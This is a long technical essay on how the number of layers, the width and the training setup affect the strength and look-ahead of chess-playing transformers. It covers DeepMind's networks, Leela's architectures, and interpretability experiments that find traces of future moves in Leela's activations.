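DiffuSearch starts with the current board and blanks for a future line, normally four moves long. In each round, the network predicts a value for every blank, keeps the predictions it is most confident in, and erases the rest. Later rounds can revise the first move using the future moves predicted in earlier rounds. After 20 rounds, DiffuSearch plays the first move of the completed line.

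| Layers | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain transformer, same move as Stockfish (%) | 29.6 | 35.4 | 36.9 | 36.6 | 35.0 |
| DiffuSearch, same move as Stockfish (%) | 11.3 | – | – | 48.7 | 51.9 |

The plain transformer stopped improving at 4 layers and had lost almost two points by 16. DiffuSearch was much worse than the plain transformer with a single layer, but overtook it with more layers and was still improving at 16. So how much extra layers help depends on what the network has to compute. To fill in a future board correctly, it has to apply the rules to one move after another, which seems to require depth.

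The decline at 16 layers may be overfitting. The plain transformer had only 6.6 million labels to learn from, one best move per position, while action-values from the same number of games would have provided 193 million. If it is overfitting, the plateau would reflect the amount of data more than anything about chess.

Besides having a different target, DiffuSearch runs the network up to 20 times per move, so it has many more serial steps than its number of layers suggests. In a smaller experiment on 10,000 games, Ye and colleagues trained an ordinary transformer to write out the same future moves and boards from left to right. It matched Stockfish on 27.4 percent of boards, compared with 22.1 percent for the plain version and 41.3 percent for DiffuSearch. Learning to predict future moves and boards helped a little by itself, but most of the gain came from combining it with DiffuSearch's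 repeated revision.

### Widening and deepening larger networks

DeepMind's main networks allow a comparison at larger sizes. The 136-million-parameter network is four times as wide as the 9-million one, and both have 8 layers. The 270-million network has twice as many layers as the 136-million one, and both have a width of 1,024. Quadrupling the width multiplies the parameter count by 16, which is four doublings, while doubling the depth doubles it once. Dividing each Elo gain by the number of parameter doublings makes the two steps comparable.

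| Source of the ratings | 9M | 136M | 270M | Elo per doubling, wider | Elo per doubling, deeper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament, first version | 2007 | 2224 | 2299 | 54 | 75 |
| Tournament, later version | 2025 | 2259 | 2299 | 59 | 40 |
| Tournament by Monroe and colleagues | 2044 | 2257 | 2299 | 53 | 42 |
| Lichess, against bots | 2054 | 2156 | 2299 | 26 | 143 |

The largest network has the same rating in every row because the tournaments use its Lichess rating as their fixed point. Only the differences between ratings are informative, and they are inconsistent. Width comes out ahead in the later version and in the tournament that Monroe and colleagues played with the released networks, while depth comes out ahead in the first version and on Lichess. The margins of error are wide enough to explain the differing tournament results. Monroe and colleagues report a margin of at least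 36 points either way for each rating. The Lichess ratings come from games against a changing set of opponents, and the middle network played only 169 games there.

The evidence that the added layers helped is clearer on puzzles. In tests by Monroe and colleagues, the 136-million-parameter network solved 92.7 percent of 10,000 puzzles and the deeper 270-million-parameter network solved 94.2 percent, each with a margin of error of about half a percentage point. The deeper network therefore failed on about a fifth fewer puzzles. From 9 to 136 million parameters, failures fell by about 15 percent with each doubling in size.

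Going from 8 to 16 layers helped at width 1,024 but made no measurable difference in the small networks. One possible reason is that a wide network can use layers that a narrow one cannot. Another is that the large network's parameters doubled, while the small network was made narrower to make room for its extra layers. Comparing the large 16-layer network with an 8-layer network about 1,450 wide, which would have the same 270 million parameters, could show which explanation is right, but DeepMind's networks do not include one of that shape.

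The *Chessformer* experiments vary width but not depth. Monroe and colleagues compared the playing strength of two small networks with 8 layers each. The network with a width of 256 was 87 Elo stronger than the one with a width of 192, and it solved 64.2 percent of the puzzles compared with 61.5 percent. The researchers also trained the four Maia-3 networks, all with 8 layers, to predict the move that a human with a given rating will play.

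| Width | Parameters | Human moves predicted correctly (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 192 | 3 million | 54.8 |
| 256 | 5 million | 55.4 |
| 512 | 23 million | 56.6 |
| 1,024 | 79 million | 57.1 |

Width has diminishing returns too. The first step roughly doubles the parameters and adds 0.6 points, while the last more than triples them and adds 0.5. Some of the levelling off comes from the task, since nobody can predict every move of an erratic player. Monroe and colleagues found that increasing model size improved predictions several times more for strong players than for weak ones.

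Maia-3 also takes the player's rating as an input, so the role of depth can be studied within a single network. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) keeps all the parameters fixed and changes only the rating. At higher ratings, the network relies on attention in deeper layers. The paper compares this with human players, who plan further ahead as they gain expertise. The finding links later layers with stronger play but does not show that those layers plan, because subtle patterns that only strong players notice might also take more layers to assemble than crude ones.

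Training shallower networks from scratch, as in the depth series, tests something different from reading moves out of the early layers of a finished network. *Iterative Inference in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2025) takes the second approach, reading out a move after each of Leela's 15 layers and having the resulting players compete. However, Leela's training never required its early layers to produce a finished answer.

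### Leela's fifteen layers

The Leela project (Lc0) has tried dozens of transformer designs with the aim of winning games. Its *Transformer Progress* gives the dimensions of four generations, with ratings for play from the policy alone, relative to T78, the project's strongest convolutional network.

| Network | Date | Layers | Width | Feed-forward size | Heads | Parameters (millions) | Policy Elo |
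|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BT1 | August 2022 | 12 | 1,024 | 1,536 | 8 | 92 | +13 |
| BT2 | March 2023 | 15 | 768 | 1,024 | 12 | 82 | +123 |
| BT3 | October 2023 | 15 | 768 | 1,024 | 24 | 105.5 | +179 |
| BT4 | February 2024 | 15 | 1,024 | 1,536 | 32 | 191.3 | +270 |

BT2 was three layers deeper than BT1, a quarter narrower and about a tenth smaller, and it was 110 Elo stronger. Depth may not explain all of that gain, because BT2 also introduced smolgen, which adds a board-dependent term to the attention scores. Lc0 estimates that smolgen makes a network play as if it were 50 percent larger, on top of a similar gain from a simpler set of fixed terms.

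The step from BT3 to BT4 helps convert that estimate into Elo. It gained 91 points with 1.8 times the parameters, or about 106 points per doubling. At that rate, smolgen is worth about 60 points, or about 125 if BT1 also lacked the fixed terms. The higher figure would explain the whole improvement, even after allowing for BT2's smaller size. The lower figure leaves about 65 points to divide between the extra layers, the extra heads and seven months of other changes. By this crude calculation, little of the gain has to come from depth.

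From BT3 to BT4, the number of layers stayed at 15, while the width, the feed-forward size and the number of heads all grew. So a 15-layer network still benefits from becoming wider. Lc0's table includes no network with more than 15 layers, and the later *Chessformer* networks built for maximum strength also have 15. Deeper networks may have given disappointing results, or the reason may be speed. Layers have to run one after another, so each added layer delays an engine that evaluates thousands of positions per second.

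Training also changes from one generation of networks to the next, so a newer network's advantage need not come from its shape. Lc0 (2024) compares its networks with DeepMind's on difficult puzzles and reports that accuracy has risen steadily with the size of its transformers. It also notes that two older networks, T2 and T80, have the same architecture, but T80 is considerably better at the hardest puzzles because of further reinforcement learning.

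The older convolutional networks show that the number of layers is a poor measure of playing strength by itself. In a convolution, each square receives information only from its neighbours, so information about a piece on h8 needs at least seven steps to reach a1. An attention sublayer can move it there in one step. Monroe and colleagues compared a convolutional Leela network with a depth of 40 and Leela-CF, which has 15 layers. Both have between 190 and 195 million parameters. Playing from the policy alone, the convolutional network was rated 2096 and Leela-CF 2374. The deeper network must use many of its steps just to move information across the board.

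### Where the parameters do their work

A designer can also make a transformer bigger by enlarging only its feed-forward sublayers. This adds room for combining and storing features on each square without changing the number of layers or the width of the residual stream. Studies of language models have traced much of their recall of facts to these sublayers. If a chess network's strength came mainly from many stored patterns, one might expect larger feed-forward sublayers to improve it.

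The feed-forward sublayers do very little. Language and vision models typically make the inner vector of these sublayers four times as wide as the main one. Lc0 found hardly any improvement when it raised this ratio from 1 to 4, and BT4 uses 1.5. About a quarter of BT4's parameters are in the feed-forward sublayers, compared with three quarters in DeepMind's networks.

*Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) describes a network, CF-240M, that allows a rough check of whether larger feed-forward sublayers help. Like Leela-CF, it has 15 layers, a width of 1,024 and 32 heads, but its inner feed-forward vectors have 4,096 numbers instead of 1,536. That gives it about 126 million feed-forward parameters, compared with Leela-CF's 47 million. Each network solved 93.5 percent of the puzzles using its policy. CF-240M was rated 2347 and Leela-CF 2374, a difference within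 the margin of error. The two networks also differ in how they represent board positions and how long they were trained, so the comparison could have missed a small benefit from the larger sublayers, but a large one is unlikely.

Monroe and Chalmers also tried replacing the feed-forward sublayer with a mixture of experts. In its sparse form, this design has several alternative feed-forward networks, and each square's vector goes through only some of them. The model can store much more with little extra computation, which should help a network that is short of space for patterns. The change did not improve performance. Lc0's developers also saw no improvement, and they suspect that chess transformers do not rely much on the feed-forward sublayer.

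Adding attention heads seems to be a more efficient way to gain strength. BT3 has the same depth, width and feed-forward size as BT2 but twice as many heads, and it gained 56 Elo while its computation per position rose by only 5 percent. Some of the gain comes from a new way of feeding the board into the network, which Lc0 estimates is equivalent to a 15 percent increase in size, or about 20 Elo at the rate used above. The rest of the gain suggests that a chess network benefits from having many separate ways to pass information between squares.

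We would expect this if the network traced moves across the board, but attention can also hold stored patterns. A head that links squares a knight's jump apart stores knowledge of how knights move. One head in BT4's layer 10 usually picks out the enemy pieces that can move to a given square. In one position, it links a black knight on d4 to f6, which is on the same diagonal but not a knight's move away. Lc0's explanation is that f6 already holds the information that both a black knight and a black bishop can move there. The head then picks out black knights and bishops at a knight's, bishop's or rook's distance, without matching each piece to the way it moves. This shortcut works in most positions, but in this one it produces an illegal knight move.

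## Why might extra layers stop helping?

DeepMind's small networks stopped improving somewhere between 8 and 16 layers. In the forum discussion of the work by Jenner and colleagues, one commenter reasoned that a network that used its extra layers to look further ahead should have kept solving more puzzles. The commenter suspects that the way plain feedforward networks are built or trained makes it hard for them to learn to plan further ahead.

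The comment mentions that such a network lacks both an outer search procedure like MuZero's and weight sharing, the use of the same parameters at several successive steps. To follow a line of play, a network needs a procedure for working out how a move changes the board. A program with a loop contains this procedure once and repeats it. In a transformer, every layer has its own parameters, so a network that used layers 4 to 6 for one ply and layers 7 to 9 for the next would have to learn the procedure twice. The later copy would probably also receive less training, since fewer training positions depend on the more distant ply.

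The commenter is also puzzled that the limit comes so early. Neural networks usually have spare computing power, so one that can follow a single line of play should be able to follow several in parallel. This would resemble a beam search, which keeps only the few most promising lines at each step.

But a plateau can have several causes. Training may fail to use the added layers, which is close to the commenter's view. The layers may be too narrow, since the deeper networks had to fit into the same number of parameters as the shallower ones. There may be too little data, or too much noise in Stockfish's labels, for a deeper network to learn more than a shallow one. Or training may work well, but further serial steps may add little to the kind of judgement these networks learn. Only the first of these causes would show that planning is hard to learn.

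### How the training signal reaches the early layers

Training adjusts each parameter according to its gradient, which measures how much the network's error would change if the parameter changed slightly. The calculation runs backwards from the output. At each sublayer it multiplies the signal by a Jacobian, a matrix that records how strongly each number leaving the sublayer depends on each number entering it. In a network with *n* sublayers, the signal that arrives just after sublayer *k* is

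g_k = g_n · J_n · J_(n−1) · … · J_(k+1),

where g_n is the gradient at the output. If every Jacobian shrank the signal by a fifth, only 0.8³², or about 0.08 percent, would get back through the 32 sublayers of a 16-layer network. The early layers would then hardly learn. This is the problem of vanishing gradients.

Residual connections were a remedy for it. A transformer's sublayer adds its result G(x) to its input x, so its Jacobian is I + A, where I is the identity matrix and A is the Jacobian of G. For two sublayers the product is

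(I + A₂)(I + A₁) = I + A₁ + A₂ + A₂A₁.

The first term passes the gradient back unchanged, however small A₁ and A₂ are. Only the last term reflects one sublayer using the other's result. Looking several plies ahead needs long sequences of such steps, and a sequence is of little use until most of its steps work. A network could therefore receive a healthy gradient in every layer and still learn mostly short computations.

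The position of layer normalisation also matters. This operation, LN for short, rescales each token's vector so that its numbers have a standard spread. The original transformer, as *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture* (2020) explains, normalises after each addition, an arrangement called Post-LN:

x′ = LN(x + G(x)).

Pre-LN instead normalises only the sublayer's input, x′ = x + G(LN(x)), and adds one more normalisation after the last layer. Dive into Deep Learning's *The Transformer Block* lists this as one of the main differences between modern transformers and the 2017 original, because it does not weaken the direct path from layer to layer.

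A rough calculation shows how much Post-LN weakens the direct path. Suppose x and G(x) are uncorrelated at the start of training and each has a variance of 1. Their sum has a variance of 2, so normalisation divides it by √2. This happens at both sublayers in each layer, so every layer halves the signal on the direct path. One part in 256 remains after 8 layers, one part in 65,536 after 16, and about one part in four billion after 32.

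These figures overstate the problem because the branches also carry some of the signal back. If a branch returns a signal about as strong as the one it receives, the two together have twice the variance, and dividing by √2 restores the original strength. *Understanding the Difficulty of Training Transformers* (2020) agrees with this for encoders, transformers that read their whole input at once. It reports that at the start of training, gradients vanish in Post-LN decoders but not in Post-LN encoders. Leela's networks are encoders. DeepMind calls its network a decoder, but removed the mask that normally stops a token from attending to later ones, so it also reads the whole board at once.

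Post-LN networks are still difficult to train, and *A Survey of Transformers* (2021) describes two possible reasons. One is that gradients near the output are very large at the start, so training needs a warm-up, in which the learning rate (the size of the updates) begins low and rises. The other is that Post-LN networks depend more heavily on their branches, so the same change in parameters shifts the output further. On this second account, gradients may not be the direct cause.

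Either problem could have affected the depth series. Ruoss and colleagues trained every network in the series at a learning rate of 4 × 10⁻⁴, four times the rate for their main networks, and mention no warm-up. A rate that suits 8 layers could be too high for 32 and hide part of the benefit of depth. Yet the 32-layer network did as well as the 8-layer one, and the network whose training seems to have gone wrong had only 4 layers. If vanishing gradients caused the plateau, we would expect the deepest network to suffer most.

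### Where the chess networks normalise

DeepMind's networks may not use Post-LN. Ruoss and colleagues list "post-normalization" among the improvements they took from LLaMA, Meta's family of language models, but LLaMA normalises before each sublayer. They may have meant the single extra normalisation after the last layer of a Pre-LN network. If so, the factor of 1/√2 would not apply to their networks, and vanishing gradients would be an even less likely explanation.

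Leela's case is clearer. The 15-layer network in *Iterative Inference in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* uses Post-LN with a correction called DeepNorm. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *DeepNet*, introduced this method to limit how far a training update can change the model, so that a very deep network can have the stability of Pre-LN without losing the better performance of Post-LN. It multiplies the direct path by a constant before the addition:

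x′ = LN(αx + G(x)).

*FoundationLayerNorm* (2022) gives α as (2N)^(1/4) for an encoder with N layers, which is about 2.34 for Leela's 15 layers. Under the same assumptions as before, the direct path now keeps α/√(α² + 1), or 92 percent, of its signal at each sublayer. About 8 percent remains after all 30 sublayers, compared with 0.003 percent in plain Post-LN. The real share should be higher, because DeepNorm also scales down the parameters in the branches. Weak gradients are therefore probably not why Leela's developers stayed at 15 layers.

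### Training much deeper networks

With DeepNorm, Wang and colleagues trained transformers of up to 1,000 layers, about ten times as many as earlier ones. They also tested a 200-layer model with 3.2 billion parameters on a translation benchmark with 7,482 combinations of source and target language. It beat the previous best model, which had 48 layers and 12 billion parameters, by 5 points of BLEU, a score for overlap with reference translations. The two models probably differ in more than their shape, but the result shows that transformers can benefit from far more than 16 layers on some tasks.

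Stable training does not guarantee that all those layers learn something useful. *FoundationLayerNorm* reports training a 1,000-layer version of the language model BERT for four days on one graphics card. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between, and this model finished with a perplexity of 485 million. That is far worse than guessing at random from a vocabulary of 50,000 words, which would score 50,000.

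One independent chess project ran into both problems. Its transformer predicted human moves from tournament games, and at first the developer could not train it with more than four or five layers. The developer then gave each layer a learned weighted sum of all earlier layers' outputs as its input, so that the gradient could skip directly from the last layer to the first. With this change, networks of more than 30 layers could be trained. But the 20-layer version brought no further benefit, and the developer chose 16 layers for the final run, which predicted slightly over 51 percent of the moves. The plateau therefore remained after the training problem was solved. The small computing budget or the unpredictability of human players might explain it.

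Pre-LN can waste layers in a different way. Each sublayer adds its output to the residual stream and nothing scales the stream back down, so its variance grows. If every addition had a variance of 1, the 32nd would supply only about 3 percent of the total. *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that the growth can be much faster, leaving the later layers of language models doing little more than passing their input along. It proposes dividing each layer's normalised input by the square root of the layer's position.

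*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) found that layers in the second half of several language models contribute much less than those in the first half. It also found that layers in a shallow model correspond best to layers at the same relative position in a deeper one. The deeper models seem to spread the same computation over more layers instead of adding new steps. A chess network that did this would gain little look-ahead from extra layers, even though every layer contributed to the computation.

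In reinforcement learning, by contrast, *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL* (2025) reports large gains from networks of up to 1,024 layers, where most work in the field uses two to five. These networks controlled simulated robots and learned to reach goals without a reward signal. Their success makes it hard to argue that there is a general limit on training deep networks, though it doesn't show how many layers chess needs.

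### Narrow layers, short training and noisy labels

The depth series contains some evidence that the added layers helped. Suppose that only 8 layers of the 32-layer network contributed anything. Those layers would hold about a quarter of its 8.4 million parameters, or roughly 2.1 million. Yet the network solved as many puzzles as the 8-layer network, which used all 8.4 million of its parameters. Ruoss and colleagues found that larger networks generally solve more puzzles, so a network with only 2.1 million useful parameters should have done worse.

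The extra layers therefore seem to have made up for the width given up to add them. Reducing the width also shrinks the attention heads. All networks in the series appear to have 8 heads, so at a width of 128 each head compares tokens using queries and keys of only 16 numbers, rather than 64 at a width of 512. On this reading, the curve is flat because the benefit of more layers cancels the harm from less width, so the flatness is not evidence that learning had stopped. The added layers might be looking ahead, or they might be building more elaborate patterns.

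Training time is another possible limit. The networks in the depth series each trained on about 5 billion examples. DeepMind's main 9-million-parameter network has the same shape as the 8-layer network in that series, but it trained on 41 billion examples from ten times as many games. It solved 88.9 percent of 10,000 puzzles. Some of its gain over the 8-layer network may come from its lower learning rate or the different set of puzzles, but a network of this shape could clearly still improve a good deal after 5 billion examples. If deeper networks learn long computations late in training, the series may have stopped before their advantage appeared.

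The training labels seem a less likely cause. Ruoss and colleagues trained networks on evaluations from Stockfish with 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 or 0.5 seconds per move. The networks solved 84.0, 85.4, 84.3 and 83.3 percent of the puzzles respectively, so ten times as much search time made no clear difference. Dividing the winning chances into more bins also had little effect, with scores between 83.0 and 84.4 percent for anything from 16 to 256 bins. But both tests used the default 8-layer design, and a deeper network might learn distinctions that an 8-layer one misses.

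The range of moves and positions labelled may matter more than the accuracy of the labels. The training data includes every legal move in each position, and most of those moves are bad for ordinary reasons, such as losing a piece or weakening the king. A network can greatly reduce its average error by learning to recognise these reasons. Positions in which the fifth ply of a forced line changes the evaluation are much rarer. Erik Jenner noted in the forum discussion that the look-ahead mechanisms his team found in Leela appeared to be much less common in random positions than in the selected puzzles, and that much of Leela's strength comes from good decisions in normal positions. Layers that improved only deep tactics would have little effect on the average error, so training would do little to develop them.

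### What a fixed number of layers rules out

Even perfect training cannot add serial steps to a forward pass. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) measure how many such steps a network can perform. They break its calculation into elementary operations on at most two numbers and find the longest chain in which each operation depends on the previous result. For a language model, opaque serial depth is the longest such chain between points where the model produces readable text. A chess network produces nothing readable during its pass, so the chain runs from input to output.

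Layers and width have very different effects on this chain. Adding up 1,024 numbers takes ten rounds of pairwise addition, because each round halves how many are left. Twice the width adds just one round to such a sum. Twice the layers doubles the whole chain. For a transformer with *L* layers, *T* tokens and width *D*, the chain grows at most in proportion to

L × (log T + log D).

Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate that Gemma 3 27B, a Google language model with 62 layers, can perform at most 11,662 operations in a row, or about 190 per layer. At that rate, DeepMind's 16-layer chess network could perform at most about 3,000. Most of these would go into the sums inside matrix multiplications, leaving far fewer for steps such as moving a piece and checking the result.

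Stockfish has time for many more serial operations. It spent 50 milliseconds on each move, which is 185 million clock cycles on the 3.7-gigahertz processor that Ruoss and colleagues used for their Lichess games. Some of that work could run in parallel, but a network with about 3,000 serial operations can't repeat the engine's calculation in its original order.

In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) distinguish between matching outputs and matching steps in their version of the measure. A shallower model that only matches another model's benchmark results does not count as equivalent to it.

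The number of serial steps has to be considered together with the circuit's size, because a huge lookup table can replace a long calculation with a short one. Each square on a chessboard can be empty or hold one of 12 kinds of piece, which gives 13⁶⁴, or about 2²³⁷, arrangements. A circuit could look up the answer for any of them with a chain of only a few hundred operations, but it would need an entry for each arrangement. Brown-Cohen and colleagues exclude such tables by limiting the circuit's size relative to the network's number of parameters.

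Complexity theory gives more general limits. In a transformer with a fixed number of layers, the longest chain of operations stays constant or grows only with the logarithm of the input length, depending on the assumptions. If widely held conjectures are true, circuits with such short chains cannot solve some problems that ordinary programs solve efficiently. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that one of these problems is planning in Markov decision processes, where an agent chooses actions whose results are partly random.

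A few extra layers can let a transformer solve problems it otherwise could not. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) that a transformer whose number of layers grows with the logarithm of its input's length can decide whether a path connects two points in a graph. Under a standard conjecture, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can do this for graphs of every size.

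These theorems concern inputs that grow without limit, but a chessboard always has 64 squares. So we can't use them to determine whether 8 or 16 layers are enough for a particular kind of chess calculation.

### Covering several plies in one layer

Equating a layer with a ply would also be a mistake. Chess players know many shortcuts that replace a sequence of moves with a single test. Suppose White, to move, has a pawn on a4, and no other piece can interfere. The pawn needs four moves to reach a8, and Black's king catches it if the king is at most four moves from that square. Playing the race out takes eight plies. A network only has to compare the pawn's and the king's distances from a8, which it can calculate in parallel.

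Some shortcuts are more general. Suppose the vector for each square of an empty board lists the squares a knight can reach from there in one move. If each vector then collects the lists of all the squares on its own list, it contains the squares a knight can reach in two moves. Each further round doubles the distance, to four moves and then eight. A knight can reach any square in at most six moves, so three rounds are enough. Attention is well suited to this kind of collecting.

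Doubling works here because the knight's options depend only on its square. In a real game, each move changes the board, and the opponent chooses every second move. To join two stretches of four plies, a network would need the outcome of the second stretch for every position in which the first might end. With 30 legal moves per position, there are about 810,000 such end positions. Even storing only the most promising ones would take width. Shortcuts of this type save serial steps by using more width, but the deepest networks in DeepMind's series had to be narrower.

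In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024), Abulhair Saparov and colleagues tested whether transformers find the doubling method by themselves. They trained small transformers to find the next step on a path through a graph. A program generated the graphs, so there was no shortage of data. With a carefully chosen mix of training examples, the networks learned to search. For each point in the graph, they stored the set of points reachable from it. Each layer merged these sets into larger ones, so the search distance could grow exponentially with the number of layers.

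As the graphs grew, however, the networks found the task harder to learn, and adding parameters did not solve the problem. This is probably the best support for the commenter's suspicion, because it shows that a transformer can have trouble learning to search even with unlimited training examples. Chess could be easier in one respect, because the board is small and its geometry never changes, but it could also be harder, because the graph of positions is enormous and the input shows only one of them.

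### Experiments that could separate the explanations

The most useful missing evidence is the error on the training boards. A deeper network can always match a shallower one of the same width if its extra layers add nothing. If a 16-layer network ends up with a higher training error than an 8-layer one of equal width, training has failed to find a solution that exists. The depth series cannot test this because its deeper networks are also narrower. Ruoss and colleagues' loss curves compare networks by total size and by amount of training data.

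| Explanation | Expected error on training boards | Useful control |
|---|---|---|
| Training fails | Higher for deeper networks of the same width | Add warm-up or DeepNorm, and tune the learning rate for each depth |
| Layers are too narrow | Flat at a fixed parameter count, lower when width is held constant | Train 8, 16 and 32 layers at width 256 |
| Too little data | Lower for deeper networks, with no gain on new boards | Use more games |
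| Labels are too noisy | Similar floor for shallow and deep networks | Give Stockfish more time when labelling data for deeper networks |
| More serial steps gain little | Flat even with enough width, data and well-tuned training | Compare results by length of the winning line |

To control for size, the constant-width test would also need a second set of networks with 8 layers each, widened to match the parameter totals of the first set. Every network should train until its error stops falling, because the 9-million-parameter design was far from its limit.

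Another approach is to take a trained 8-layer network, insert eight layers that initially leave its output unchanged, and then train both it and the original for equally long. If the enlarged network improved while a 16-layer network trained from scratch did not, the obstacle would be the path training takes from a random start, because the same design can represent the better solution.

Even with results sorted by the length of the winning line, failure on the long lines would be hard to interpret, because the network might be unable to learn the calculation or might have had too few examples of it. Adding many positions where Stockfish changes its preferred move only after a deep search to the training data would help separate these two possibilities.

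## Do the network's activations contain future moves?

Changing a network's shape and counting the puzzles it solves gives only indirect evidence of how it chooses a move. Jenner and colleagues looked for specific future moves in the activations of a trained network, the 109-million-parameter Leela. At its output, Leela scores each move from just two vectors, one for the square the piece leaves and one for the square where it lands. They guessed that if earlier layers work in a similar way, information about a later move would be on that move's own squares.

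In this research, a move is one turn by one player (a ply), so the "third move" is the player's next turn after the opponent's reply. In the mating position with the knight sacrifice, the first move is knight to g6, the second is the pawn capturing it, and the third is rook to h4.

### Puzzles that a weaker network fails

The researchers wanted positions in which Leela was likely to need look-ahead. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning line of at least three plies. They kept a puzzle only if Leela gave each of the player's moves a probability of at least 50 percent and Little Demon 2, a tiny network with 390,000 parameters, gave each of them at most 10 percent. Little Demon 2 also had to give the opponent's reply at least 50 percent, so that the reply was fairly obvious. About 22,500 puzzles (2.5 percent) passed.

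The researchers kept only solved puzzles so that they would know which line to look for, because a network that fails a puzzle might be representing any of many wrong ones. They used the weaker network to remove puzzles that simple rules can solve. In their forum post, Jenner and colleagues report that results on unfiltered puzzles were noisy and often weak, and that the same effects appeared much more reliably after filtering. They set the thresholds by looking at a few puzzles and did not tune them to the later experiments' results.

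The filtering leaves a narrow sample of sharp tactical positions in which Leela outplays a much smaller network, and sacrifices are overrepresented. In 83 percent of the filtered puzzles, the first two moves land on the same square, usually because the opponent captures the piece that has just moved. The figure for the original set is 47 percent. Most of the effects described below are weaker when the two squares differ.

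### Swapping the activations of one square

The first experiment uses activation patching, which measures how much a network's output depends on one part of its activations. The researchers slightly alter a puzzle so that the winning move no longer works. They run the network on the altered board, then run it on the original while replacing one set of activations with the corresponding set from the altered board. If the output changes a lot, the replaced activations carried information that the later layers used.

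To find the altered boards, a program tried a few hundred small changes to each puzzle, such as adding or removing a pawn or moving another piece. It kept changes that cut Leela's probability for the winning move to below 10 percent but had little effect on the output of Little Demon 2, a weaker network. These changes spoil the move for a reason that the weaker network does not detect.

In the knight puzzle, the altered board has something on h6, where it blocks the rook's check along the h-file. White would then be giving up the knight for nothing. One patching experiment on this puzzle goes as follows:

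1. Run Leela on the altered board and save the vector at h4 after layer 10.
2. Run Leela on the original board as far as layer 10.
3. Replace the vector at h4 with the saved one and leave the other 63 squares alone.
4. Let the remaining layers finish, and compare the probability of the knight move with its normal value.

The researchers measure the change in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of the correct move. Across all the puzzles, patching the third move's landing square after layer 10 lowered the log-odds by 1.88 on average. A reduction of that size lowers a probability of 50 percent to 13 percent, or 80 percent to 38 percent.

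For comparison, Jenner and colleagues took the square with the largest effect in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the landing squares of the first and third moves. The average reduction was 0.55, enough to lower a move's probability from 50 to 37 percent. This comparison is demanding because they picked the most important of about 61 squares after seeing the effects, while the theory specifies the third move's square in advance.

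The important square also changes from layer to layer. In the knight puzzle it is h6 in the early layers, h4 around layer 10 and g6 near the end. The researchers expected h6 and g6, since the two boards differ only at h6 and the output reads the knight move's score from g6. The role of h4 is more surprising because the knight move does not involve that square.

Patching the opponent's landing square has no comparable effect, even in puzzles where the opponent and the player land on different squares. The researchers suggest that the reply may be too obvious to matter, or that removing the opponent's best reply gives the network no reason to reject the first move. In some puzzles, patching the third move's square has no effect either. Erik Jenner told Filan that he could explain many of these cases individually, but accepted that readers might not find this convincing.

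### A link from the third move to the first

If information at h4 influences the choice of the knight move, some attention head has to carry it to g6. The researchers patched the output of each of Leela's 360 heads in turn, and L12H12 (head 12 in layer 12, counting both from zero) had a much larger average effect than any other.

A head has 64 × 64 = 4,096 attention weights, one for each pair of squares. In L12H12, the weight that lets the first move's square draw on the third move's square is the largest in 29.8 percent of puzzles. The researchers then ablated this weight, meaning they set it to zero. It is one of about 1.5 million attention weights in the network, yet ablating it lowered the log-odds of the correct move by over 1.5 in more than a tenth of puzzles, enough to take the move's probability from 50 to 18 percent. Ablating the head's other 4,095 weights had a much smaller effect.

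Still, the reduction was smaller than 1.5 in most puzzles. When the first two moves land on different squares, removing the other 4,095 weights does more damage than removing that one weight. L12H12 therefore seems to be a mechanism mainly for sacrifices, and the network must rely on something else for other tactics.

A second attention experiment had a broader effect. The researchers identified 22 heads whose weights follow knight moves, 27 that follow bishop moves and 29 that follow rook moves. If the third move was a rook move, they blocked the rook heads from carrying information from the rook's new square to any square except the one it came from. The network could still represent the move, but had less access to what a rook on the new square would attack. They ran the experiment on puzzles with lines longer than three plies, where the third move has further consequences.

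In 60 percent of these puzzles, the log-odds fell by at least 1.5. Blocking the heads for other piece types, or blocking a random square, had little effect. The piece is not yet on that square, so this is perhaps the most direct sign that the network uses the consequences of a future move, but these heads probably also have many simpler uses.

### Reading the third move with a probe

The third line of evidence comes from a probe trained to read the third move from Leela's activations. It imitates the way L12H12 matches squares. For each candidate square y, the probe computes the score

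(U h_y) · (V h_1) + c,

where h_y is the vector at y, h_1 is the vector at the first move's landing square, U and V are learned matrices that reduce each vector from 768 numbers to 32, and c is a learned constant. It then converts the 64 scores into probabilities. A second probe of the same form finds the square from which the piece starts.

The researchers trained the probes on 70 percent of the puzzles and tested them on the rest. Accuracy peaked at 92 percent after layer 12. The same kind of probe reached only 15 percent on a copy of Leela with random parameters. Picking one of 64 squares at random would be right less than 2 percent of the time, so even 15 percent shows that a probe can learn something from the board alone. But most of the probe's accuracy depends on what Leela has computed.

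The 92 percent applies to puzzles that Leela solves and whose third move is predictable, so it doesn't measure how often the network represents its next turn in ordinary play. Jenner told Filan that he would have found the result suggestive but hard to interpret on its own. Subtracting the probe's direction from the activations often made the network play worse, but so did random changes of similar size. The team has not shown that adding a different future move to the activations makes the network choose a different first move.

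The probe and the interventions compensate for each other's weaknesses. The probe is plainly about future moves but shows only a correlation. Patching and ablation show a causal effect, but linking it to future moves takes some interpretation. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, repeated all three analyses with similar results on puzzles the network solves, and also found traces of future moves in puzzles it gets wrong.

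### The fifth and seventh moves

Cruz applied the same methods to longer lines and sorted the puzzles by where the pieces land. Each digit in a puzzle's label stands for a move's landing square, and moves that land on the same square share a digit. The knight puzzle is labelled 112 because the knight and the pawn both land on g6 and the rook lands elsewhere. Cruz found that the importance of a future move depends heavily on the type of tactic.

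| Last three moves of the line | Three-ply label | Five-ply label | Effect of patching the final landing square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent captures the piece that just moved, player then moves elsewhere | 112 | 11223 | strong |
| All three land on different squares | 123 | 11234 | moderate |
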